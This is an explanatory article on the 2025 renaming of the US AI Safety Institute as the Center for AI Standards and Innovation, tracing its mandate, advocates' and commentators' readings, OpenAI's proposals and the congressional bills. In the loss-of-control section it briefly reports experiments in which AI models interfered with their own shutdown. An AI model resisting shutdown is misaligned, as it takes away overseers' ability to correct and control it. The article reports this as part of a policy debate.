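# Reactions to the Renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

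## What was renamed, and what the new mandate said

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small government office that tested advanced artificial intelligence models and worked on safety standards for them. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the office would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

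The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, dropping "safety" from its name. Observers disagreed over how much of the government's work on AI risk was dropped too. Judging this requires first knowing what the office did before the change and what the Commerce Department told it to do afterward.

### AISI before 2025

The Biden administration announced AISI in November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, and in the same week as President Biden's executive order on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) gave the new body the lead in the government's work on "AI safety and trust", especially in evaluating the most advanced models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how someone could misuse it. AISI would also help develop standards for safety, security and testing,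 develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers test environments in which to study emerging risks and "address known impacts". The department expected it to work with universities, companies and civil society, and to coordinate with similar institutes in allied countries, including the UK's.

Elizabeth Kelly became AISI's first director in February 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. That month AISI also launched a consortium of outside organizations, which had about 280 members by October, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. AISI's wide scope included risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to the American National Standards Institute's summary of its May 2024 strategy, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

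Despite that scope, AISI could not order a company to hand over a model or hold back a release. NIST has no regulatory authority, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out in its comments on the institute. AISI relied instead on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. Under these agreements, AISI would receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They also covered joint research on evaluating capabilities and reducing risks, and AISI planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Neither agreement was legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

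AISI was also short of money. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that NIST had $10 million to set up AISI in fiscal year 2024, when NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 percent. The group backed NIST's request for a further $47.7 million. No law established AISI. A commerce secretary had created it at a president's direction, so a later secretary could remake it in the same way.

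### January to May 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order soon after he took office on January 20, 2025. AISI was founded to support the Commerce Department's duties under that order, but the repeal did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. It left AISI without a clear assignment. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year, and Kelly, who led AISI, left on February 5. The administration's plans for the institute were unclear then, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Kelly wrote on leaving that its mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation".

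A plainer sign came two days later, when Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, citing three people with knowledge of the plans, that the American delegation to the AI summit in Paris would include White House science officials but no technical staff from AISI. The administration had canceled the AISI representatives' trips, along with those of other Commerce and Homeland Security officials.

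Vice President JD Vance led the delegation. He opened his speech on February 11 by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he said was the title of the conference "a couple of years ago" (Shivaram, 2025). He added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025). But he said this did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025). The speech showed that the word "safety" had become unwelcome at the top of the administration, but it gave much less indication of whether the government would stop testing models for dangerous capabilities.

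That same week, on February 14, British Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said in a statement that the institute's work "won't change" (Government Technology, *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*).

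The British institute's mandate did change in part, at least on paper. The government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Politico found that its website no longer referred to "unequal outcomes" or harm to "individual welfare". *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, collects these details and quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, who said that it still took seriously the problem of keeping oversight and control of very advanced systems. Transformer read the change as a return to catastrophic risks that dropped the social questions, and as an attempt to please Trump. It expected other governments to follow.

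British ministers said openly which subjects their institute would drop, and its chair said which it would keep. When the American institute was later renamed, Lutnick's department was less clear about both.

AISI's survival was in doubt within days. On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts were part of the campaign by DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, and targeted probationary workers, who are typically in their first year of a federal job. Most of AISI's staff were on probation because the institute was so new, and Meyer judged that the firings might put an end to it. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, told him that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

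Some evidence at the time suggested that the institute would survive. AISI had just chosen Scale AI as its first authorized outside evaluator of models, and Transformer doubted that Scale, whose former executive Michael Kratsios was helping to write Trump's AI policy, would have signed if it expected the institute to close. Lutnick had also praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing in January, where he said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI in which the United States would set standards that the world would follow, as it had in cybersecurity.

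AISI "narrowly" escaped the worst of the cuts, according to the May 29 Axios story *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Two sources told Axios that the administration planned to adopt that name within days. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, including international engagement. Members of Congress had earlier suggested new names of their own. The administration's planned name still included "safety" five days before Lutnick's announcement.

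That detail counts against a simple account in which the administration decided to give up safety work and then chose a name to match. Either the duties changed in the last few days along with the name, or officials regarded the duties they published on June 3 as close to the old ones. Axios also wrote that NIST's funding would be a better indicator of the administration's priorities than the name, and the administration had already proposed cutting NIST's budget.

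### The statement of June 3

The official text is a press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which described the change as a plan to "reform" the agency. A later hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026) used a similar verb, "restructured". The office stayed inside NIST.

Lutnick's statement is the most combative part of the release. He complained that officials had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This is hard to follow as a description of AISI, since the institute could not regulate anyone and its agreements with developers were voluntary. Lutnick still kept national security as the reason for testing, promising in his next sentence that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems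 "secure to our national security standards".

The department then set out six duties. Compared with AISI's documents of 2023 and 2024, they fall out as follows.

| | AISI, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | Standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines for measuring and improving security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| **Kept, with a narrower focus** | Voluntary agreements with developers; evaluation of risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; unclassified evaluations of risks to national security |
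| **Kept** | Coordination with other federal agencies | Coordination with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies |
| **Added** | No counterpart | Assessment of adversaries' AI systems, their spread, their security flaws and any foreign influence through them |
| **Enlarged and redirected** | Alignment with allied institutes | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation; US "dominance" of international AI standards |
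| **No longer named** | Authentication of AI-generated content; test environments for researchers; work with civil society | No counterpart |

CAISI would keep the institute's core work of signing voluntary agreements, testing models and writing guidance. The department now described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for such testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, a trade-press report on the announcement, also reported that guidance, testing and evaluation remained the center's main business.

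The purpose of the testing narrowed. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department did not define "demonstrable", and "such as" leaves the list open, so the phrase could exclude much or little depending on who applied it. The list does not include loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Commentators soon argued over whether the wording left room for that risk. Public safety and individual rights, which AISI had listed alongside national security, are absent. The release uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name, and the guidelines that CAISI would write concern "security". That term usually refers to protection against attackers and deliberate misuse, while safety also covers accidents and systems that fail on their own.

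The additions nearly all concern foreign countries. Two of the six duties deal with rival AI systems. Under one, CAISI would compare the capabilities of American and adversary models, track the adoption of foreign systems and assess the state of international competition. Under the other, it would search adversaries' systems for security flaws, including backdoors (hidden means of access or control) and other "covert, malicious behavior". The search for flaws is technical work of a kind that AISI's staff could do, and a concealed backdoor is a safety problem by most definitions, but ranking national competitors has less to do with protecting people from AI.

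The sixth duty departs most clearly from AISI's mandate. CAISI would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work for American dominance of international standards. AISI had worked internationally from the start, and Nextgov/FCW reported that one purpose of its talks with allies was a level playing field for companies that operate globally. The same report called CAISI's duty a new international focus, but the new part was opposing other governments' rules, which gave a testing office a role in trade diplomacy.

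The omissions are harder to weigh. A press release may not list all of the center's planned work, so the omission of content authentication and civil society does not prove that work in those areas ended. The department also did not mention the center's existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, its staff size or its budget, all of which would matter more to its capacity than the list of duties.

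### Lutnick at the AI Honors dinner

Lutnick explained himself more freely that evening at the AI Honors, a black-tie gala for officials, executives and lobbyists at the Waldorf Astoria in Washington. The gala took place on June 3, after the afternoon's announcement, according to the host's account, the Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and The Georgetowner's *Washington AI Network Hosts Inaugural AI Honors Gala*. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* wrongly dates it to May 27, which would mean that Lutnick revealed the final name two days before Axios reported a different one.

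According to Hollywood on the Potomac, a society newsletter, he explained the new name by saying that AI safety is "sort of an opinion-based model", whereas Commerce is "the standards department". He cited cybersecurity as the department's great success. He had made the same argument at his confirmation hearing, but without criticizing the word "safety".

Lutnick's most widely quoted remarks come from a report by the entertainment news site Deadline, which the Washington AI Network reproduces. He said that as AI models changed, people would want somewhere to ask, "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He added, "And we're not going to regulate it." Companies would go to the center voluntarily. AISI had worked on the same terms, so the promise not to regulate did not change the office's role. AISI had also existed to study whether models are safe, the question Lutnick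 wanted the center to answer.

A week later, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, presented the change to the agency's outside advisory committee. On his slide (Burkhardt 2025, *NIST Announcements*), he described CAISI as industry's point of contact for testing and research and noted that it would remain within NIST. The slide omitted the assessment of adversaries' AI and the campaign against foreign regulation.

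## How safety advocates and commentators read the change

In June 2025, outside observers had little information beyond the press release, and they interpreted it very differently. Some welcomed the office's survival, and several reporters thought it would do the same work under a new name. Others thought the government had changed its priorities, or noticed that one risk had disappeared from the list.

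### Relief that the office survived

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was among those who welcomed the change. MacKenzie's press release for the group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted him calling it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson credited this to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. He approved of the center's focus on security flaws, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models. He added that the challenge for lawmakers was to give the center "sufficient resources and authority".

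Carson had sounded far more worried in February, when the administration seemed about to fire much of AISI's staff. Meyer quoted him calling the cuts "a gift to China", and he told Axios that losing so many technical employees would "gravely undermine" American leadership in AI. Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to see when AI was likely to trigger nuclear and biological risks. He thought the firings would save a trivial amount of money and cripple "the only office protecting us against catastrophe".

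By that standard, the office's survival alone was good news. In June it was still inside the same agency and had written instructions to test models for biological and cyber risks. That low standard probably explains much of the warmth of Carson's statement, but not his view that a name matters less than the work. He had taken that position days before the reports of firings, when Britain renamed its own institute. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him as saying, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on."

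Carson's group also had a tactical reason to stress continuity. It wanted a Republican administration and Congress to fund the office, and would have gained little by presenting it as a Biden project that was being scaled back. In its June press release, the group pointed out that NIST's work on frontier AI began under the first Trump administration and that the president's new budget proposed to maintain funding for AI research, but it did not mention the proposed cuts to NIST.

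The best reply to Carson is that an office can keep its mission but lack the resources and authority he requested. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a later proposal for a stronger body, described CAISI's funding as precarious and its powers as inadequate for assessing the most advanced threats independently. In 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said that the center was not under threat but that the government had "sidelined" it. Carson was right that the office would survive, but it did not gain the influence he wanted for it.

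### The same work under another name

Reporters who compared the office's duties before and after the change mostly found continuity. In *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, Whitford (2025) wrote for the regulatory news service MLex that the move did not appear to "dramatically alter" the office's work. She attributed the new name to Republicans' aversion to the word "safety", which they associated with burdensome regulation and stifled innovation.

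FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* likewise described the primary role as "more or less the same". FedScoop, which covers federal technology, saw this as part of a pattern in which the administration talked about AI very differently from its predecessor but kept several of the same activities, such as using federal land for data centers. FedScoop also cautioned that some of the administration's approach would remain unclear until it published its AI Action Plan, the national AI policy statement it was then preparing.

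There was good evidence that some officials disliked the word "safety." Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, and on the evening of the announcement Lutnick dismissed AI safety as a matter of opinion. But other officials may not have shared this dislike, since the planned name that Axios reported on May 29 still included the word.

In February, before the renaming, a former senior Commerce Department official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might have no short-term effect, but that losing sight of what the most powerful models could do would be dangerous later. The interpretation of the change as branding depends on the center continuing to track those capabilities, and a list of its duties cannot show whether it did.

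Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thought the renaming could be a disaster or a tactical move to calm certain people down. The center might now oppose attempts to make AI secure, or the administration might have made an empty gesture to please critics such as Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Mowshowitz found the center's tasks remarkably similar to AISI's. He noted that even the ambition for America to set the world's AI standards was old, although he joked that the administration now hoped to do it without setting any.

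He objected mainly that the department had told the center to look for backdoors and other covert behavior only in adversaries' systems. He argued that American models could have hidden flaws too, and that the government needed to know about them. He wanted the center to test American models after their release, in addition to any voluntary testing beforehand. He acknowledged that Lutnick might understand all this and have chosen the wording because it sounded patriotic.

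The press release partly resolves Mowshowitz's uncertainty. In the opening paragraphs, the U.S. Department of Commerce promised to identify "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", so the center could look for flaws in American models without exceeding its mandate, but it had no specific duty to search them for backdoors. His uncertainty was reasonable, since the same text could support a thorough testing program or one aimed mainly at China.

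### A change of priorities

A month after the announcement, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that more than the name had changed. Paulo Carvão is a former IBM executive and a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, and his co-authors were Harvard undergraduates. They described two competing visions of AI governance. One emphasizes long-term risks and public accountability, while the other, which they call accelerationism, puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. They saw AISI as part of the first vision and CAISI as moving toward the second.

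Some safety advocates and commentators quoted Lutnick's promise that standards would no longer limit innovators, and compared the new center to the single "front door" to government that OpenAI had requested in March. They also argued that "security" is a narrower aim than "safety". Security work deals with technical and operational matters that people can document and measure. Safety, as they used the word, implies a commitment to minimize harm more broadly, account for long-term risks and prevent new models from creating catastrophic threats.

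Carvão had been milder in a newsletter post on June 4, the day after the announcement. He called the administration's emphasis on standards and "proactive AI diplomacy" reassuring, and judged that the center retained some of AISI's core objectives. The plan also matched what he had heard from congressional staff in April. But he found Lutnick's language about national security "somewhat contradictory". He wanted Congress to fund the center permanently and establish it in law. At the end of the post, he doubted whether security would be enough.

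By July, that doubt had become the main argument, although the facts about the center had barely changed. Both pieces quote Lutnick's complaint about censorship, cite OpenAI's proposal and distinguish security from safety. Neither identifies a test that CAISI had canceled. The July article adds political context, especially a proposed moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had just removed from a budget bill. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, published in June, had made a similar connection, calling the change at AISI "unsurprising" at a time when technology companies were benefiting from the administration's policies.

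This context makes a change of priorities plausible, but the daily work of a small technical office can differ from an administration's priorities. Carvão and his co-authors thought CAISI could still become a "crucial first node" in a better system of oversight if it preserved long-term safety research, set standards openly and gave academics and the public a meaningful role.

#### What the public comments show

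The July article added an analysis of public comments on the AI Action Plan. Carvão and colleagues reported that 41 percent of submissions from Big Tech supported accelerationism, while close to 94 percent of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. They concluded that the move from AISI to CAISI ignored the voices of civil society.

None of those respondents was commenting on the renaming, which Lutnick announced more than eleven weeks after the comment period closed. The period ended on March 15, according to NITRD, the federal research program that published the 10,068 responses. The comments could show only what people wanted from AI policy in general.

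The two percentages are also hard to compare, because the 41 percent figure for Big Tech covers one of the six worldviews used to classify the comments, whereas the 94 percent figure for civil society covers three. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) describe the method in a working paper, *The People Have Spoken*. They had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sort the comments by type of institution and assign each one a primary and a secondary worldview. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed almost perfectly on the type of institution and about 85 percent of the time on worldview. The researchers then refined their instructions to reduce errors.

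Some technology companies also fit those three categories. The working paper found that established business suppliers often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI, while the leading AI labs and internet platforms tended toward accelerationism. Anthropic, which argued for safety, was an exception.

The "Big Tech" group consisted of sixteen named companies, so one company's submission could move the group's result by several percentage points. The "civil society" group was unusually broad, including individuals, universities and advocacy groups, but also governments, trade associations and large companies outside the technology industry, such as JPMorgan and PepsiCo.

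Individuals dominated that second group, and most of them wrote about copyright. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a think tank's analysis of the same comments, found that about 93 percent came from individuals. Around 95 percent of those concerned AI and copyright, with many focusing on artists, so nearly nine in ten of all the comments were about copyright. IFP considered more than 90 percent of the individual submissions very short and without substance, whereas Carvão and his co-authors filtered out only 485 comments in total.

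The 94 percent figure therefore reflects public anger over copyright much more than opinion on testing advanced models. Organizations' recommendations are more relevant to AISI. IFP found proposals to fund and empower a hub of government experts, such as AISI, to test models and develop standards. It also found support for a well-funded "AI Security Institute", which suggests that at least some of the people who wanted this work to continue were willing to drop the word "safety".

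### The risk missing from the list

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, made a more specific objection, pointing out that the announcement did not mention loss of control. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* repeated this point that week but otherwise expected the center to do "much of the same work". Lovely's point is easier to test than a general claim about priorities, because an earlier presidential instruction allows a direct comparison.

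In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that put AISI in charge of voluntary, unclassified safety testing of frontier models before their release. The memorandum listed four areas of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". It also allowed for other risks "as appropriate". The department's June 2025 list contained only the first three areas, in the same order.

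Other parts of the two texts match closely. Biden had made the Commerce Department, acting through AISI, the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, and Lutnick's department gave CAISI nearly the same role. This is strong evidence that the center kept its main job. It also makes it seem more likely that the fourth item was left out deliberately, since whoever drafted the new mandate seems to have worked from the old one or something close to it.

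Biden's memorandum directed AISI to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, subject to the companies' cooperation. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks and weapons, carry out malicious behavior autonomously, and automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities. The last two abilities are not the same as loss of control, but they would make it more serious, because a model that can act for long without human help is much harder to stop.

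The omission matters because the three remaining examples mainly concern what people might do with AI. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) had warned against focusing only on misuse in February, when Britain renamed its institute. The group thought American policymakers could safely copy the new name as long as AISI worked on both misuse and technical risks in the systems themselves. It argued that considering only misuse was like worrying about an airplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the plane. The group closed for lack of funding in the week of the June 3 renaming, Transformer reported.

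The main reply to Lovely is that the words "such as" left the list open, and the center could also study autonomy as part of its cybersecurity work. A test of whether a model can break into a network without human help measures some of the abilities that would make an uncontrolled system dangerous, but not whether the model would disobey its operators or resist being shut down.

"Demonstrable" is the more restrictive word. By June 2025, researchers had reported that, in experiments, models had interfered with their own shutdown. Transformer quoted a Wall Street Journal article on the subject, in which Judd Rosenblatt called getting AI to do as people ask "an unsolved R&D problem", but also recommended a critique of the article by the policy writer Dean Ball. The experiments placed models in contrived situations, so critics could fairly ask how much the results revealed about ordinary use.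 An official who wanted to study loss of control could cite them as a demonstration of the risk, while a skeptical one could dismiss them as artificial.

The June wording thus allowed work on loss of control but did not require it. Biden had told AISI to test for autonomy, whereas Lutnick's department let the center's future leaders decide whether to do so.

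## How industry and Congress responded

No law defined the office's duties, so Lutnick's department could leave much to the center's leaders. In July 2024, more than 45 companies, trade associations, universities and advocacy groups had urged Congress to pass a law making AISI permanent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon signed the appeal, as did groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

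Much of the signatories' case was commercial. They argued that many businesses hesitated to adopt AI because they could not judge its risks, and that voluntary guidelines from NIST would help them without adding regulation. They also warned that without AISI the country risked "ceding leadership" to others that were developing their own metrics and standards. They quoted AISI's slogan, "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." Some of the largest AI developers had therefore endorsed the idea that safety work helps innovation, less than a year before Lutnick promised to free innovators from limits.

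In October, the technology trade association ITI and Carson's advocacy group ARI sent congressional leaders a second letter, with more than 60 other signatories (ITI and ARI, 2024). Anthropic and Google, which had not signed in July, signed this one. The signatories asked the House and Senate to agree on a final bill and to fund "pre-deployment testing and evaluation of the resilience and safety of AI systems".

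### Two bills and two names

The Senate and House bills gave the office different names. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, by Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young, kept "AI Safety Institute". The House bill, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, would have set up a "center for AI Advancement and Reliability" to research AI "robustness, resilience and safety", according to the committee transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. Obernolte's bill thus dropped "safety" from the name months before Lutnick did, but kept it as a subject of research. The companies that signed the October letter praised both bills, so they seem to have cared little about the name.

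Neither bill became law. Supporters of Cantwell and Young's bill had hoped to attach it to the annual defense policy bill, but a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, resisted, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. In early February 2025, Obernolte said he would reintroduce his bill, with the same name for the office. Later that month, when AISI's staff faced dismissal, Obernolte's office declined to tell Axios whether he still planned to.

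### OpenAI's "front door"

In OpenAI's March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), proposed "reimagining" AISI as a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government. Companies would share their models on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and the government would offer them several things in return.

A single office would spare a developer from approaching each agency separately, since expertise on dangerous capabilities is scattered across the government. Under the October 2024 memorandum from the White House (2024), for example, the National Security Agency (NSA) was to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities, while the Energy Department handled nuclear risks. Lehane also wanted the government to share classified intelligence about threats, protect the information that companies handed over and make it easier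 for them to win government contracts.

The most valuable item was relief from state laws. Lehane proposed giving participating companies liability protection, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. He said in an interview carried by Insurance Journal that this exemption should be part of companies' incentive to participate. The Commerce Department could not grant the exemption by itself, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would require an act of Congress.

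In June, Lutnick's department called CAISI industry's "primary point of contact," which sounded much like the "front door" OpenAI had proposed. But Biden's memorandum had given AISI that role in almost the same words five months before Lehane wrote OpenAI's proposal, so the phrase is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence.

CAISI's duties concerning foreign AI are better evidence. Lehane had asked the government to compare American AI with competitors' and adversaries' AI, and to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". The U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI both tasks, including a search for "backdoors" and "malign foreign influence". Lehane also proposed that American diplomats represent companies' interests in standards bodies and encourage "pro-growth" policies among foreign regulators. CAISI has a similar duty to resist burdensome foreign rules.

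Like OpenAI, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wanted more work on China. In late May, they wrote to Lutnick in support of AISI. They stressed its importance in "understanding, predicting, and preparing for" China's progress in AI, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET saw CAISI's duty to assess American and adversary systems as an endorsement of that goal. The letter came only days before the announcement, so it may have supported a decision that officials had already made. Still, it shows that AISI had defenders in both parties before it was renamed.

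The center was close to the office OpenAI had described, which gives some support to Carvão and his co-authors' view that it had moved toward industry. But the June statement offered companies no liability protection, relief from state laws, classified intelligence or easier contracts, which were most of the benefits OpenAI had proposed.

### Little public reaction in June

June 2025 statements about the new name by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or the main trade associations are hard to find, as are direct comments by members of Congress from either party. MacKenzie reported that Carson credited lawmakers and industry groups with helping the office survive, but their support for keeping it does not show what they thought of its new name or narrower mandate.

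Companies and lawmakers who said nothing about the new name did not necessarily approve of it. Companies that hoped to work with the Commerce Department had little reason to criticize it over a name, especially when the testing remained voluntary. Lawmakers who wanted to establish the office by law would need Republican votes, which gave them a reason to stay quiet too.

*Ranking Member Cantwell Opening Statement at Today's Hearing*, from a Senate hearing on the AI Action Plan that September, does not mention the center. In it, Cantwell complained that about seven bipartisan AI bills had left the Commerce Committee and then stalled. She hoped that NIST and the Commerce Department would continue to play a "very big leadership role". She also wanted a "Tech NATO", in which the United States and its partners would set technology standards. That is closer to AISI's cooperation with allied institutes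 than to the American "dominance" of standards that Lutnick's department had promised.

Three months after the renaming, Cruz, who now chaired the committee, used his opening remarks to announce a bill that would let companies seek two-year waivers from federal rules that obstructed their use of AI. *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, shows that he did not mention the center in those remarks either.

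### OpenAI asks for a stronger center

By June 2026, OpenAI was calling on Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it enough money to test frontier models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also called for the director to report to the commerce secretary or another senior Cabinet official, and for the center to have faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computers.

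OpenAI had also changed its mind about voluntary testing. It proposed requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the center had enough staff and equipment. Under the proposal, the center could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If the center missed a legal deadline for finishing its tests, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

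The company wanted the center to study more than the three examples in the June 2025 statement. The company's list of severe risks included loss of control, which Lovely had found missing a year earlier. It especially prioritized recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, and wanted CAISI to develop ways to measure it.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to support this plan. It still wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks, although it now proposed basing the federal rules on those of California, New York and Illinois. The tests would also apply to its leading competitors, and officials could not use them to stop a product. But mandatory testing and published results would constrain OpenAI more than the agreement it signed in 2024, so its proposal is strong evidence that at least one leading developer wanted the center to do more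 testing.

That same week, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the NSA a central role in evaluating advanced models. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's preference for CAISI's civilian scientists. The disagreement was milder than the headline suggests, since OpenAI called the order "an important step forward" and differed with the White House mainly over which agency should lead.

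### The bills of 2026

The effort in Congress to codify the office had resumed early in 2026. Obernolte told a House hearing that AISI and CAISI had "many of the same functions", and that it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that codifying CAISI was important.

Obernolte called the center's model evaluations essential for the agencies that regulate particular industries, but Kratsios wanted the center to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's real strength. A law that followed Kratsios's preference could make the center permanent but reduce the number of models it tests.

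Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill in February with Democrat John Hickenlooper and Republican Marsha Blackburn, who had also joined them in 2024. The bill now used Lutnick's name for the office. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, still had a heading about authorizing the "NIST AI Safety Institute" directly above a sentence about CAISI. The sponsors had evidently adapted their old text to the new name.

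The bill's supporters included the Business Software Alliance, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), three trade groups that had signed the October 2024 letter supporting AISI. The groups had therefore backed the office under both names, and at least one was worried about its lack of resources. SIIA said that the UK institute had ten times the staff and funding of its American counterpart.

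Obernolte's new House bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is more detailed. He introduced it on June 18 with colleagues including Democrat Valerie Foushee and Republican Brian Babin, the chair of the House Science Committee. It would rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. In the draft, an entry for the table of contents still has "Standards" in place of "Security".

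| | Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | AI Security and Innovation Act (House) |
|---|---|---|
| **Name for the office** | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| **Main powers** | Develop guidelines, benchmarks, evaluations and documentation standards; create test environments with national laboratories | Test American and adversary models; measure risks to national and economic security; support standards; advise the National Security Council directly |
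| **Money** | No amount in the sponsors' announcement | $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027–2032 |
| **Voluntary or mandatory** | Voluntary standards; no mandatory testing announced | Voluntary testing agreements; no power to regulate |
| **Latest known step** | Reintroduced in February 2026 | Approved 29–0 by the House Science Committee on June 25, 2026 |

The House draft keeps most of CAISI's June 2025 mandate but omits the duty to oppose foreign regulation. It would let the center run classified as well as unclassified evaluations, and would add nuclear and radiological threats to the list of risks. It would also bring the center's international work closer to AISI's by letting it exchange information and staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries.

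Companies would gain some of the protection that Lehane had requested. The center could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. But the law would expire after five years, so the office would not become permanent.

#### Money and autonomy

Funding was the main unresolved issue when the committee considered the bill on June 25. The proposed $20 million was twice the most that Congress had provided for 2026, but Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he then withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right amount. Babin also favored an increase but did not want to "undermine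 future progress on the bill". Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted the draft's limit of 15 technical experts hired under special pay rules.

Even at the higher figure, the bill would only authorize the money. Congress would still have to provide it in a separate spending law.

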